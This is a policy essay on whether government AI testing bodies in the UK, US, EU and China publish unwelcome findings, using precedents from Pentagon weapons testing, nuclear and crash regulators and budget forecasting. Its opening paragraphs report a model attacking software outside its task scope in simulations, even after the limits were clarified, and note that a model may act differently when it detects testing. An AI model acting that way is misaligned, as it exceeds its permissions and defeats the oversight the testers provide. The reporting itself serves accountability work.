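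The September report on GPT-6 Astra followed up on this behaviour in a simulation. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after the testers clarified the limits in its instructions. The main limitation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), is that a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation. The filters were off again, so the rates don't describe the product customers use.

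On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, one standard protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the institute spent much of its report on such caveats.

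The press left out some of the detail. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* gave figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, presumably from one of the fastest runs. Readers of that story would think the attack took about a third of the time and money it typically did.

The timing suited the government. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had seen the results before he called on 30 November for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, and they were made public the next day. He also asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Alarming findings help a prime minister who wants such an agreement, so in this case the institute's frankness served his interests.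 The long list of caveats is some evidence that he didn't dictate the text.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier. The company said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stronger protections. If the institute finished its tests before the release, customers learned the result about two weeks late, but the finishing date isn't public.

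### The tests that nobody outside can count

These reports show that UK AISI can publish unwelcome findings about powerful companies, but they can't show how often it decides not to. AISI listed 41 posts on its website between the beginning of February and 26 October 2026. Four named a particular model in their titles: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

The institute had examined other models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had received Mythos and Fable before release. The developers' safety documents also cite its findings on both models and on GPT-5.6. The list of posts has no separate evaluation of Fable or GPT-5.6, and Mythos 5 appears mainly because of the July incident. The institute may have given other findings only to the companies or to other parts of government.

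The public list does not show how many models the institute tested. If it tested five and reported on four, there is little to worry about, but if it tested 40, readers could learn very little about its habits from those four reports.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents. If these aren't enough to check whether a developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for source code and for access to the model through the developer's usual interface or other technical means.

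Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

These powers make it harder for a developer to punish the testers by cutting off their access, but the Commission must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model and must give reasons when it asks for access. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. It may also supply only what the request covers, whereas a willing partner might mention a problem that the testers hadn't thought to ask about.

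Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and information whose release could damage an investigation or public security. The evidence that a model gives real help to an amateur attacker may contain many trade secrets, even though the conclusion itself is unlikely to be one. The developer also has a strong incentive to define trade secrets broadly.

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose the most serious risks, but not the results of its evaluations. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is stricter because it requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions. People can still request documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. The EU's courts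 can overrule a refusal.

The Commission mostly published instructions for developers before its enforcement powers began. In July 2025 it issued a code of practice, guidelines on which companies the rules cover, and a template for describing training data. None of these contains results from the Office's own tests of a named model. Developers that sign the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to send the Office a report on the risks of their most powerful models. They publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial details. The Office can therefore learn far more about a model than it tells the public, even without running a test.

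The Office belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy, whose leaders have interests besides testing. The Office is also responsible for helping European companies develop and use AI. As with CAISI, this role would conflict most with testing when the Office had a bad finding about a home company, such as the French developer Mistral.

The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The following week, Reuters reported that the Commission had held up a fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected. The Commission imposed the fine, almost €3bn, a few days later. That was a competition case over online advertising, so it shows only that trade worries can delay the Commission's enforcement decisions, but a finding about an American AI model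 would also have to pass through the Commission.

### China's many testers

China divides AI testing among several ministries and research institutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission, is the main regulator of chatbots. It issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and public security. Each has its own reason to take part. For example, the industry ministry promotes Chinese technology companies, and the public security ministry runs the police.

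Article 3 of the measures gives the state a dual mandate by committing it to weigh development and security equally. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. They must also cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide technical help. Inspectors must keep state and commercial secrets. The law therefore lets regulators examine a model, as in the EU, but also gives them grounds to withhold their findings.

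China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document of February 2024, requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

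The first group of risks concerns "core socialist values" and includes threats to the political system. Others concern discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. Most are about what a chatbot might tell its users. A model could do well on a test for these risks and still be able to help an amateur break into a hospital network.

The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed its registration process, without their scores. It had listed 346 by the end of March 2025. Outsiders cannot tell from the list whether a missing service failed, is still waiting or never applied.

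Other bodies look at the more extreme dangers. The standards committee behind the 2024 requirements published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version, in September 2025, covered weapons and loss of human control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs an AI safety benchmark. Bodies with overlapping roles could offer useful second opinions, but the overlap also makes it hard to know which one should have published a particular finding.

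The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities and institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that the association's main job at that point was to represent China in international discussions. It had no clear role as a central testing body.

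One of its members, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published detailed tests of named Chinese and foreign models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets two levels of danger, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. The laboratory's researchers found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. The laboratory drew the lines itself and also develops AI models, so it has an interest in where the lines are set. Its method is public, though, so other researchers can challenge it.

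Outsiders can check some of these findings by testing open-weight Chinese models themselves, as CAISI has done, but they have no comparable way to check how the regulators handle their own findings. If the CAC learned that a popular Chinese model was dangerous and told only the developer and the security services, a foreign tester might find the same danger but would not learn that the CAC already knew.

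A Chinese institute would probably find it hard to publish a result that embarrassed the leadership, since the state funds the institutes and controls the press. This inference rests on how the system is organised and doesn't show that anyone suppressed a particular test. Chinese officials may also receive franker reports in private than the public record suggests.

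## Publication rules and how they have been evaded

Officials in China, the US, the UK and the EU may see franker AI test results than the public does. No US, UK or EU law requires the government testers to publish their findings. The nearest precedent for such a law requires a Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work in combat to report to Congress. That requirement has existed for more than 40 years, and officials have found several ways to evade it.

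### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles had failed soldiers in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it, according to a letter Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. The office oversees field tests in which typical soldiers use a weapon under realistic combat conditions.

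The office's founding law, now section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, gives the director access to all the Pentagon's test records and the right to take views straight to the Defense Secretary without anyone's approval. By 31 January each year, the director must send a report to Congress, the secretary and the armed services at the same time, so neither the secretary nor the services receive the final text before Congress does. The services may comment on a draft, but their comments go in an appendix, and the director can go ahead without them if they are late. The report must also assess any waivers of planned tests. An early version of the law required reports on individual weapons to reach Congress in "precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as they had reached the secretary.

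The office cannot stop a weapons programme, officials told CNN, so its influence depends on people reading its reports, which often contained bad news. One described continuing reliability problems, by then mostly in the software, in a new jammer for Navy aircraft. The testers could "not draw definitive conclusions" about how well it would work in combat, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related*. They published this uncertain result and stated its limits, though a more cautious body might have withheld it as immature.

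### A new label, fewer tests and late reports

In December 2021 Raymond O'Toole, the acting director, announced that Congress would receive a version of the annual report marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that isn't secret but that officials may not share freely. Defense News reported in *Censoring weapons tests risks troops' lives, says Warren* (2022) that the public version left out information about more than 20 programmes, including the CH-53K, a troubled Marine Corps helicopter. O'Toole said he wanted to give Congress details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands".

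The law at the time required an unclassified version only when the report to Congress was classified, so it did not cover a report that was controlled but not classified. Congress closed this gap in December 2022 by requiring a version free of all such controls. But it did not specify how much that version must contain, so a director could leave out the same 20 programmes and arguably still obey the law.

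In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts of about 74% of the testing office's staff and almost 80% of its budget, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The letter from Warren's office, citing a Government Accountability Office audit, reports that the testing office's civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the weapons programmes it oversaw from 265 to 173. The Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, gives 251 and 152 programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before the cuts, probably a misreading of the audit. In all three accounts, between 90 and 100 programmes dropped off the list. On the letter's figures, the testing office went from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six.

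The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the missing programmes. In other cases, officials decided that oversight was no longer necessary, so the office stopped examining those weapons and had no new findings to suppress.

The office's remaining work suffered too. Some staff became responsible for weapons in fields they didn't know. For about two months they also could not use the central database of test results, because Hegseth had ended the contract with the nonprofit institute that ran it. GAO also said the armed services might be using fast-track purchasing to avoid realistic tests. In February 2026, about 110 projects were on the main fast track, and only 15 of them were on the office's list.

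Deadlines have not worked well either. The office sent Congress its report for 2025 on 13 March 2026 (DOT&E, 2026), about six weeks after the legal deadline. Congress had also given it 60 days to explain how the cuts affected testing. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that it had not done so by May. Section 139 sets no penalty for a late annual report.

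### The reports disappear from the website

On 30 July 2026 the office's new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised Senator Elizabeth Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

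The Pentagon's argument has some force, because AI can quickly do work that would take an analyst months. But anyone who wanted the old reports could have copied them years ago. On 17 August, POGO found that the office had removed only the links, and that the files were still public at their old addresses. POGO then posted copies on its own site. If the office had been seriously worried about spies, it would probably have removed the files first. The argument is better suited to future reports, but it applies to almost anything a government publishes about its defences, and it gets stronger as AI improves.

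Critics suspect that the Pentagon wants less scrutiny while its spending grows. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times it was "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a $1.5 trillion budget. He also expected Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, to do badly in realistic tests. In 2025 CNN carried a denial that Golden Dome was the reason for the staff cuts; the stated reason was "rooting out redundancies". Neither side has produced a document that establishes the motive.

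Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, urging him to restore the reports and asking what analysis had led to their removal. They argued that Congress had always intended the public to have an unclassified report. That may be true, but section 139 requires the director to send such a report to Congress and does not mention the public.

A separate section of the U.S. Code does require the Defense Secretary to post reports to Congress on a public website, and POGO thinks the removal appears to violate both sections. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the secretary may withhold anything whose release he decides would harm national security. The Pentagon's reported statement doesn't mention such a decision. The requirement dates from December 2013, so roughly half of the removed reports are too old for it,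 and it doesn't specify how long a report must stay online. The removal clearly defeats the purpose of the law, and for the newer reports it probably breaks the law too, unless Hegseth has formally used the security exception.

The two lawmakers asked for answers by 26 August, but the Pentagon does not appear to have replied publicly. The next annual report is due on 31 January 2027. Congress will still be entitled to a version without restrictions, which any member could post online.

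### British rules for research and statistics

Under Britain's publication protocol for social research by civil servants (Government Social Research, 2015; last updated 2022), departments should normally publish a study within 12 weeks of agreeing the final text. The 12 weeks don't begin until the department accepts that the text is final, so a department that wants more time can ask for another draft. Government agencies and other public bodies outside the departments need not follow the protocol. A test of an AI model's hacking skills would hardly count as social research anyway, so UK AISI probably has no deadline under it.

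There is little evidence on how well departments comply. The most revealing is still Sedley's inquiry, which found that much of the government couldn't list its studies. The Welsh Government promised to keep following the protocol between 2016 and 2018, and reviewers recorded that publication "did not change", according to Open Government Partnership's *Government Social Research Publication Protocol*. This isn't necessarily a failure, since Wales had promised only to carry on as before. The reviewers also judged that outsiders could not verify the promise, which is a more serious weakness.

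The central government was still working on its procedures long after 2015. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Statement on Compliance with the Concordat to Support Research Integrity, 2023-24* describes plans to publish research proposals before the work begins and findings promptly when it ends. The 2024-2025 statement describes an Evaluation Registry with full details of the department's evaluations, run by a team that serves the whole government, which would have helped Sedley a great deal.

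British official statistics have stricter rules. Statisticians normally announce the exact release date at least four weeks ahead and publish at 9.30am. Ministers and a few officials can generally see the figures at most 24 hours earlier, and the Office for National Statistics stopped giving this early access to its own figures in 2017. Because the date is public before ministers know whether the figures are welcome, a postponement is easy to notice. Ministers also have little time to prepare a favourable story, let alone ask for changes.

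The Office for Statistics Regulation (2025) checks compliance with the rules for statistics. Since 2021 it has campaigned for public bodies to show the same openness by default when they publicly use other data and analysis. Otherwise, ministers can quote a helpful number from an unpublished study while nobody outside government can read the rest.

Inflation figures come out every month, but AI tests happen irregularly, whenever a company has a new model. Medical research is also irregular, so it uses a deadline instead of fixed publication dates. Since 28 April 2026, the sponsors of British medicine trials have had to publish a summary of results within 12 months, according to the Health Research Authority's *Publishing your research findings*. A year would be too long for an AI model, but a deadline suits work that doesn't follow a timetable.

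### Why freedom-of-information requests are a weak substitute

A publication rule is useful even where anyone can request government records under freedom-of-information law, because people rarely request a report they don't know exists. An American agency can sometimes refuse to confirm that it has a record, if doing so would reveal a secret. A refusal can also take a long time to overturn, as it did with the British shale gas study.

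The US Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for most of what an AI test report contains. One protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a company. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the government can withhold commercial information if the company keeps it private and provided it under a promise of privacy. The government doesn't have to show that disclosure would seriously harm the company's competitive position. Scores that government testers calculated themselves are harder to withhold on this ground, but a full report will mix them with details about how the model works.

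Another exemption covers the drafts and advice that officials exchange before a decision. In 2021 the Supreme Court let two wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions on how a planned rule for power-plant cooling systems would harm protected species. The drafts stated the final views of the specialists who wrote them, but the agencies had not adopted them as final. An AI testing body could use the same reasoning to withhold a report that its superiors never approved, and their reluctance to approve it would strengthen the legal case for withholding it.

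The third important exemption covers information that officials have properly classified as secret. Judges usually give a lot of weight to officials' views on security, and the requester can't read the record to challenge those views. British law has similar exemptions and also protects unfinished research that a public body still plans to publish, if early disclosure would harm the work.

These exemptions can weaken a publication rule too. The Pentagon must post reports online unless they contain proprietary information or material exempt from freedom-of-information requests, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out while Congress was considering the change. One exempt paragraph can therefore keep a whole report off the website. A better rule would let officials remove that paragraph but require them to post the rest.

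### A rule for AI tests

A workable rule could combine the best parts of these precedents. The testing body would record each test in a public register when it begins and set a deadline for the report. It would publish the report on that date by default, and an official could withhold a particular passage only by signing a reason for doing so. The legislature would receive the full text with a classified annex. Officials outside the testing body could review the public summary only for security.

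Suppose a testing body registers its test of Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, on 1 February, when the maker delivers the version it plans to sell. The entry gives the subject (hacking), the number of tasks, the number of attempts and a deadline of 2 May, 90 days later. Heron doesn't go on sale until April, so the entry leaves out the model's name until then. The tests end on 20 March. Heron has solved 9 of the 40 tasks with one attempt at each, and 26 with ten attempts at each. The testers telephone the maker the same day.

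By 10 April the testers have written a public summary and an annex. The maker has two weeks to point out errors and trade secrets. It objects that real hospitals have human defenders, and the testers print the objection in an appendix, as the Pentagon's office does with comments from the armed services. A security reviewer then removes the steps of the attack. The reviewer would also like to remove the number 26, but leaves it in because removing it would require a signed note explaining how an attacker could use it, and the reviewer can't think of a way.

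The maker also warns that a filter to block the most dangerous requests won't be ready until 20 May. An official signs an order postponing the paragraph that describes those requests until that date, and the register shows this. Everything else is published on 2 May, and the legislature receives the full text the same day. The health ministry plans to sign its contract in mid-May, so it can read beforehand that an amateur with enough patience could use Heron to get into a hospital network. If a 12-week limit had started only when everyone agreed on the text, say on 10 April, the ministry might not have seen the report until 3 July.

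Each part of this rule would give someone a new reason to evade it, and most parts would also make developers less willing to cooperate.

| Part of the rule | How officials might evade it | What might put developers off |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry at the start | Don't start the test, or call it an informal trial | Rivals learn that a new model exists |
| Deadline | Restart the test under a new number, or publish a thin report on time | Less time to repair a weakness |
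| Release by default | Give the bad news by telephone and write a bland report | Customers read about a poor result |
| Signed reason for withholding | Sign the same vague sentence every time | They must justify each claim of a trade secret |
| Classified annex for the legislature | Move the whole finding into the annex | More people see their secrets, and somebody may leak them |
| Clearance only for security | Treat embarrassment as a security problem | They can't bargain over the wording |

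The easiest way for a testing body to evade publication rules is not to test a model, since it then has no findings to withhold. The body could reveal these gaps by listing every major model released in its country each year and marking which ones it tested. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, used to publish a similar list. Its *Publications* page offered the public a list of the weapons programmes it oversaw, dated 14 May 2026, which helped outsiders see which programmes had been removed. By August the page linked only to a list for holders of military identity cards. A copy of the AI list would therefore need to be kept somewhere that the testing body's superiors don't control, such as the legislature's library.

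Informal trials are harder to regulate. Testers often need to try a model for a few hours before they can design a proper test, and registering every such session would make the important entries hard to find. A reasonable rule might be to require registration as soon as anyone outside the team, including the developer or a minister, hears a result. Officials then couldn't act on a finding while insisting that no test had taken place. They could still move the work to another agency, so the rule should cover every body that tests models for the government, even if some entries are very brief.

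A signed reason for withholding a passage is useful only if it names the passage, the harm from publishing it and the date on which the secrecy ends. Otherwise, officials would get into the habit of giving vague reasons. An official who has to sign "publishing the figure 26 would help attackers" may hesitate, because a colleague or a committee could later ask how. Signatures won't stop an official who believes that every number is dangerous, but they will show who made the decision.

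The annex has a different weakness. It depends on legislators having the time to read it and the courage to object. They can't discuss its secrets in public, and the majority may belong to the same party as the officials who withheld the finding. They may also have trouble checking it with the company. President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to a brief item beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. An AI developer with government contracts would presumably have to do the same. To stop officials from hiding a whole finding in the annex, the rule should require the public summary to support the same overall judgement, even when the summary leaves out the evidence.

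Developers may object most to release by default, and in the United States and Britain an AI company can refuse to take part in testing. The Pentagon's testers, by contrast, can insist on seeing the armed services' records, and a drug company has to run trials before it can sell a medicine. Suppose ten AI companies now give testers private access and three would stop if the results became public. Readers would learn about the other seven companies' models, but the three that left would no longer receive private warnings about weaknesses in theirs. Those three might well be the companies with the most to hide. Nobody has measured how many companies would leave.

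The register could make leaving less attractive by recording when a developer refused a test. Customers would then have a reason to ask why, much as an audience may treat an agency's silence as bad news. American developers can currently avoid this question because, CBS News reported, the White House's confidential framework doesn't require them to reveal whether they took part in a review. The full rule would be easiest to apply in the EU, where the AI Office can demand access. In the United States and Britain, it might be wiser to start with the register, the deadline and a short public summary, and add the rest once the law gives testers a right of access.

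## Independence from ministers and sponsoring departments

A director who has to publish a report by a fixed date may owe the job to a minister who would rather withhold the report. A publication rule is therefore safer when the minister has less power over the testing body. People usually call this independence, but the word covers at least five powers, which different people or organisations can hold: appointing and dismissing the head, setting the budget, choosing the work, clearing the reports, and controlling the data.

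A reform that takes the wrong power away from ministers achieves very little. Suppose the official who clears reports stops half of all unwelcome findings, and each of the other four powers stops one in 20. About 41% of unwelcome findings then reach the public. If ministers lose only their control over appointments, the share rises to 43%. If they lose clearance instead, it rises to 81%. (In practice the powers are connected. A minister who can dismiss the director may not need a formal right to clear reports.)

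The table compares CAISSI with three older American bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts jobs.

| Power | NRC | NTSB | BLS | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing the head | President and Senate; fixed terms, but protection from dismissal now in doubt | Same as the NRC | President and Senate; four-year term without protection | Commerce Secretary |
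| Budget | Congress, mostly repaid from fees on the industry | Congress, which sees the board's own request | Congress, through the Labor Department | Congress, through Commerce and NIST |
| Choice of work | The commission, and companies' applications | Partly fixed by law | Mostly long-running surveys | Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan |
| Clearing reports | The commission | The board | The bureau, on dates announced in advance | NIST, Commerce and lately the White House |
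| Data | Companies must supply it | The board can demand it | The bureau collects it | Developers supply it voluntarily |

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

In October 1974 Congress voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had left its alarming 1965 reactor study unpublished. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors. A separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over nuclear research, promotion and weapons. The people who judged reactor safety therefore no longer worked for an agency whose success depended on building more reactors.

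Congress gave the NRC's five commissioners the same job security as the AEC's five had had. They served five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This was about the strongest protection American law offered, yet the AEC's leaders still withheld the reactor study. If they did so for the sake of the industry, as seems likely, the motive came from the AEC's own dual mandate, and no president or minister needed to pressure them.

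The split also left much of the old organisation in place. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That October, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work. Because nobody seemed to be in charge, Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will, rather than giving the NRC more independence. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

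Critics continued to charge that the NRC was too close to the industry. In 2001 its staff prepared an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year, so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare the company money. The NRC's chairman rejected this conclusion. His staff had judged that running the reactor for a few more weeks would add little risk. As a presidential candidate in 2007, Barack Obama called the NRC a captive of the industry it regulates.

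The breakup removed one reason to hide bad news, but the NRC still depended on reactor owners for much of its information. Since the 1990s, industry fees have also paid for most of its budget. These cases show that the separation was incomplete, but they can't show that it failed, because nobody knows how the AEC would have handled Davis-Besse.

### Moving the crash investigators out

The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the new Transportation Department, which also contained the aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By law the board made its own decisions, but the department housed it and handled its money. Its investigators often had to criticise the FAA, and therefore their own department.

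In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew open over Ontario. The pilots landed safely, and the National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the repairs through voluntary notices to airlines instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

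Congress removed the board from the department effective April 1975, reasoning in the law that such an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency". When the board sends a budget request or proposed legislation to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no official may insist on approving it first. The Transportation Secretary must answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days.

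Independence protects the board's warnings, but the board still can't order anyone to act on them. It began recommending systems that automatically stop trains around 1970, and Congress did not require them on major lines until 2008. The board issued its DC-10 warning while it was still inside the department, and it could not make the FAA act on that warning either.

The board also relies on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines send engineers to join its investigations as "parties", because these companies know the machines best. RAND warned in a 1999 study that this creates conflicts of interest, especially when a crash may lead to huge damages claims. CAISI has a similar problem with AI developers, but its position is much weaker. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, so an airline can't end an investigation by withdrawing its cooperation.

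### What budget forecasts show

Unlike these histories, budget forecasts let researchers measure how much independence improves a finding, because a forecast can eventually be compared with the outcome. A finance minister who wants to cut taxes has a reason to prefer an optimistic forecast.

Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what later happened. His 2011 paper, *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that the forecasts were too optimistic on average and that the error was larger for longer-term forecasts.

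| Years ahead | Average overestimate of growth (percentage points) | Average overestimate of the budget balance (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

In an economy of $1 trillion, an error of 1.5% of GDP means a deficit $15 billion larger than the government had forecast. The bias was worse in booms and in euro countries, which had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel's explanation was that governments complied with the limit by forecasting deficits below it. A rule that imposes duties once an AI model passes a danger threshold could similarly lead the people who measure the danger to underestimate it.

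Chile was an exception. Since the early 2000s its government has based its budgets on outside experts' estimates of the long-run price of copper and the economy's underlying growth. Frankel found no excess optimism in Chile's official forecasts. But this is one country, and the price of copper then rose far higher than most people had expected, which would have made almost any forecast for Chile look cautious.

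Later work covers more countries. In 2013 Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that euro-area governments above the deficit limit were especially prone to optimistic forecasts, and that the bias was smaller where an independent institution made its own budget forecasts. Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) studied fiscal councils, public bodies that check a government's budget plans. They found that merely having a council made little difference. The councils associated with better results were free from political control, assessed or produced forecasts, and were prominent in public debate. Roel Beetsma and colleagues (2019) found that forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic in countries with councils.

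The main difficulty is that honest governments may be more likely to create councils. Suppose ten careful governments overestimate their budget balances by 0.5% of GDP, and ten careless ones by 1.5%. Eight of the careful governments and two of the careless ones set up councils. Even if the councils have no effect, the average bias will be 0.7% in countries with councils and 1.3% in countries without. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that councils almost halve the bias.

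Comparing the same country before and after it creates a council removes some of this problem. But governments often create councils after a financial crisis, when they would have become more cautious anyway. The best opportunity for a fair test came in 2013, when the EU began requiring euro-area governments to use forecasts produced or endorsed by an independent body. Even reluctant governments then had to comply, although they could still choose a weak design. On balance, the evidence supports a modest benefit from independent forecasting but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

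Control of the data also matters. Rossana Merola and Javier Pérez (2013) found that forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, shared some of the national governments' biases. They explained that outside forecasters rely partly on what governments tell them. An AI testing body that is free of its minister but sees only the version of a model that the developer chooses could come to share the developer's optimism in the same way.

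Independent forecasters also make honest mistakes. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, spent years predicting a productivity recovery that did not come. People noticed the error because the office published its forecasts on a regular timetable and the real figures followed. Nothing comparable will automatically correct a wrong judgement about an AI model, so some of the benefit of independence in budget forecasting may not carry over to AI testing.

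A council can also lose its independence through its budget. Hungary's fiscal council criticised the new government's plans in 2010, and the government's majority in parliament responded by removing the funding for the council's staff.

### Dismissing the head

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Revisions are normal because many employers answer the survey late, but these were unusually large. President Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged, and within hours he fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term, but the law did not protect her from being fired sooner. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

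After the dismissal, the BLS still published bad news. Its next monthly report, on 5 September, revised June again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs. The bureau had announced the release date long before, hundreds of people had worked on the figures, and its methods were public, so a change made to please the president would have been hard to hide. But this is only one report, and fear can influence less visible choices, such as which survey to improve. CAISI has no fixed release dates and a small staff, so a dismissal there could do more damage.

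The Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's options for making the head of a testing body harder to dismiss. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress can't limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935 and probably affects dozens of agencies, according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*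 reports. It based that exception on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a testing body founded in 2023 can hardly claim.

The ruling's effect on AI testers depends on their powers. The Court said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, for example by issuing regulations or suing companies. The head of an AI regulator that could block a model would almost certainly be removable at will. Congress might be able to protect the head of a body that only tested models and published reports, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. The Court also did not settle whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head, and CAISI's director may be one. A law protecting the director would therefore have some chance of surviving in court, though probably less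 with each power over companies that Congress added.

Congress can still make a dismissal awkward. It could require the Senate to confirm the director, or require the president to explain a removal. The president must already give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

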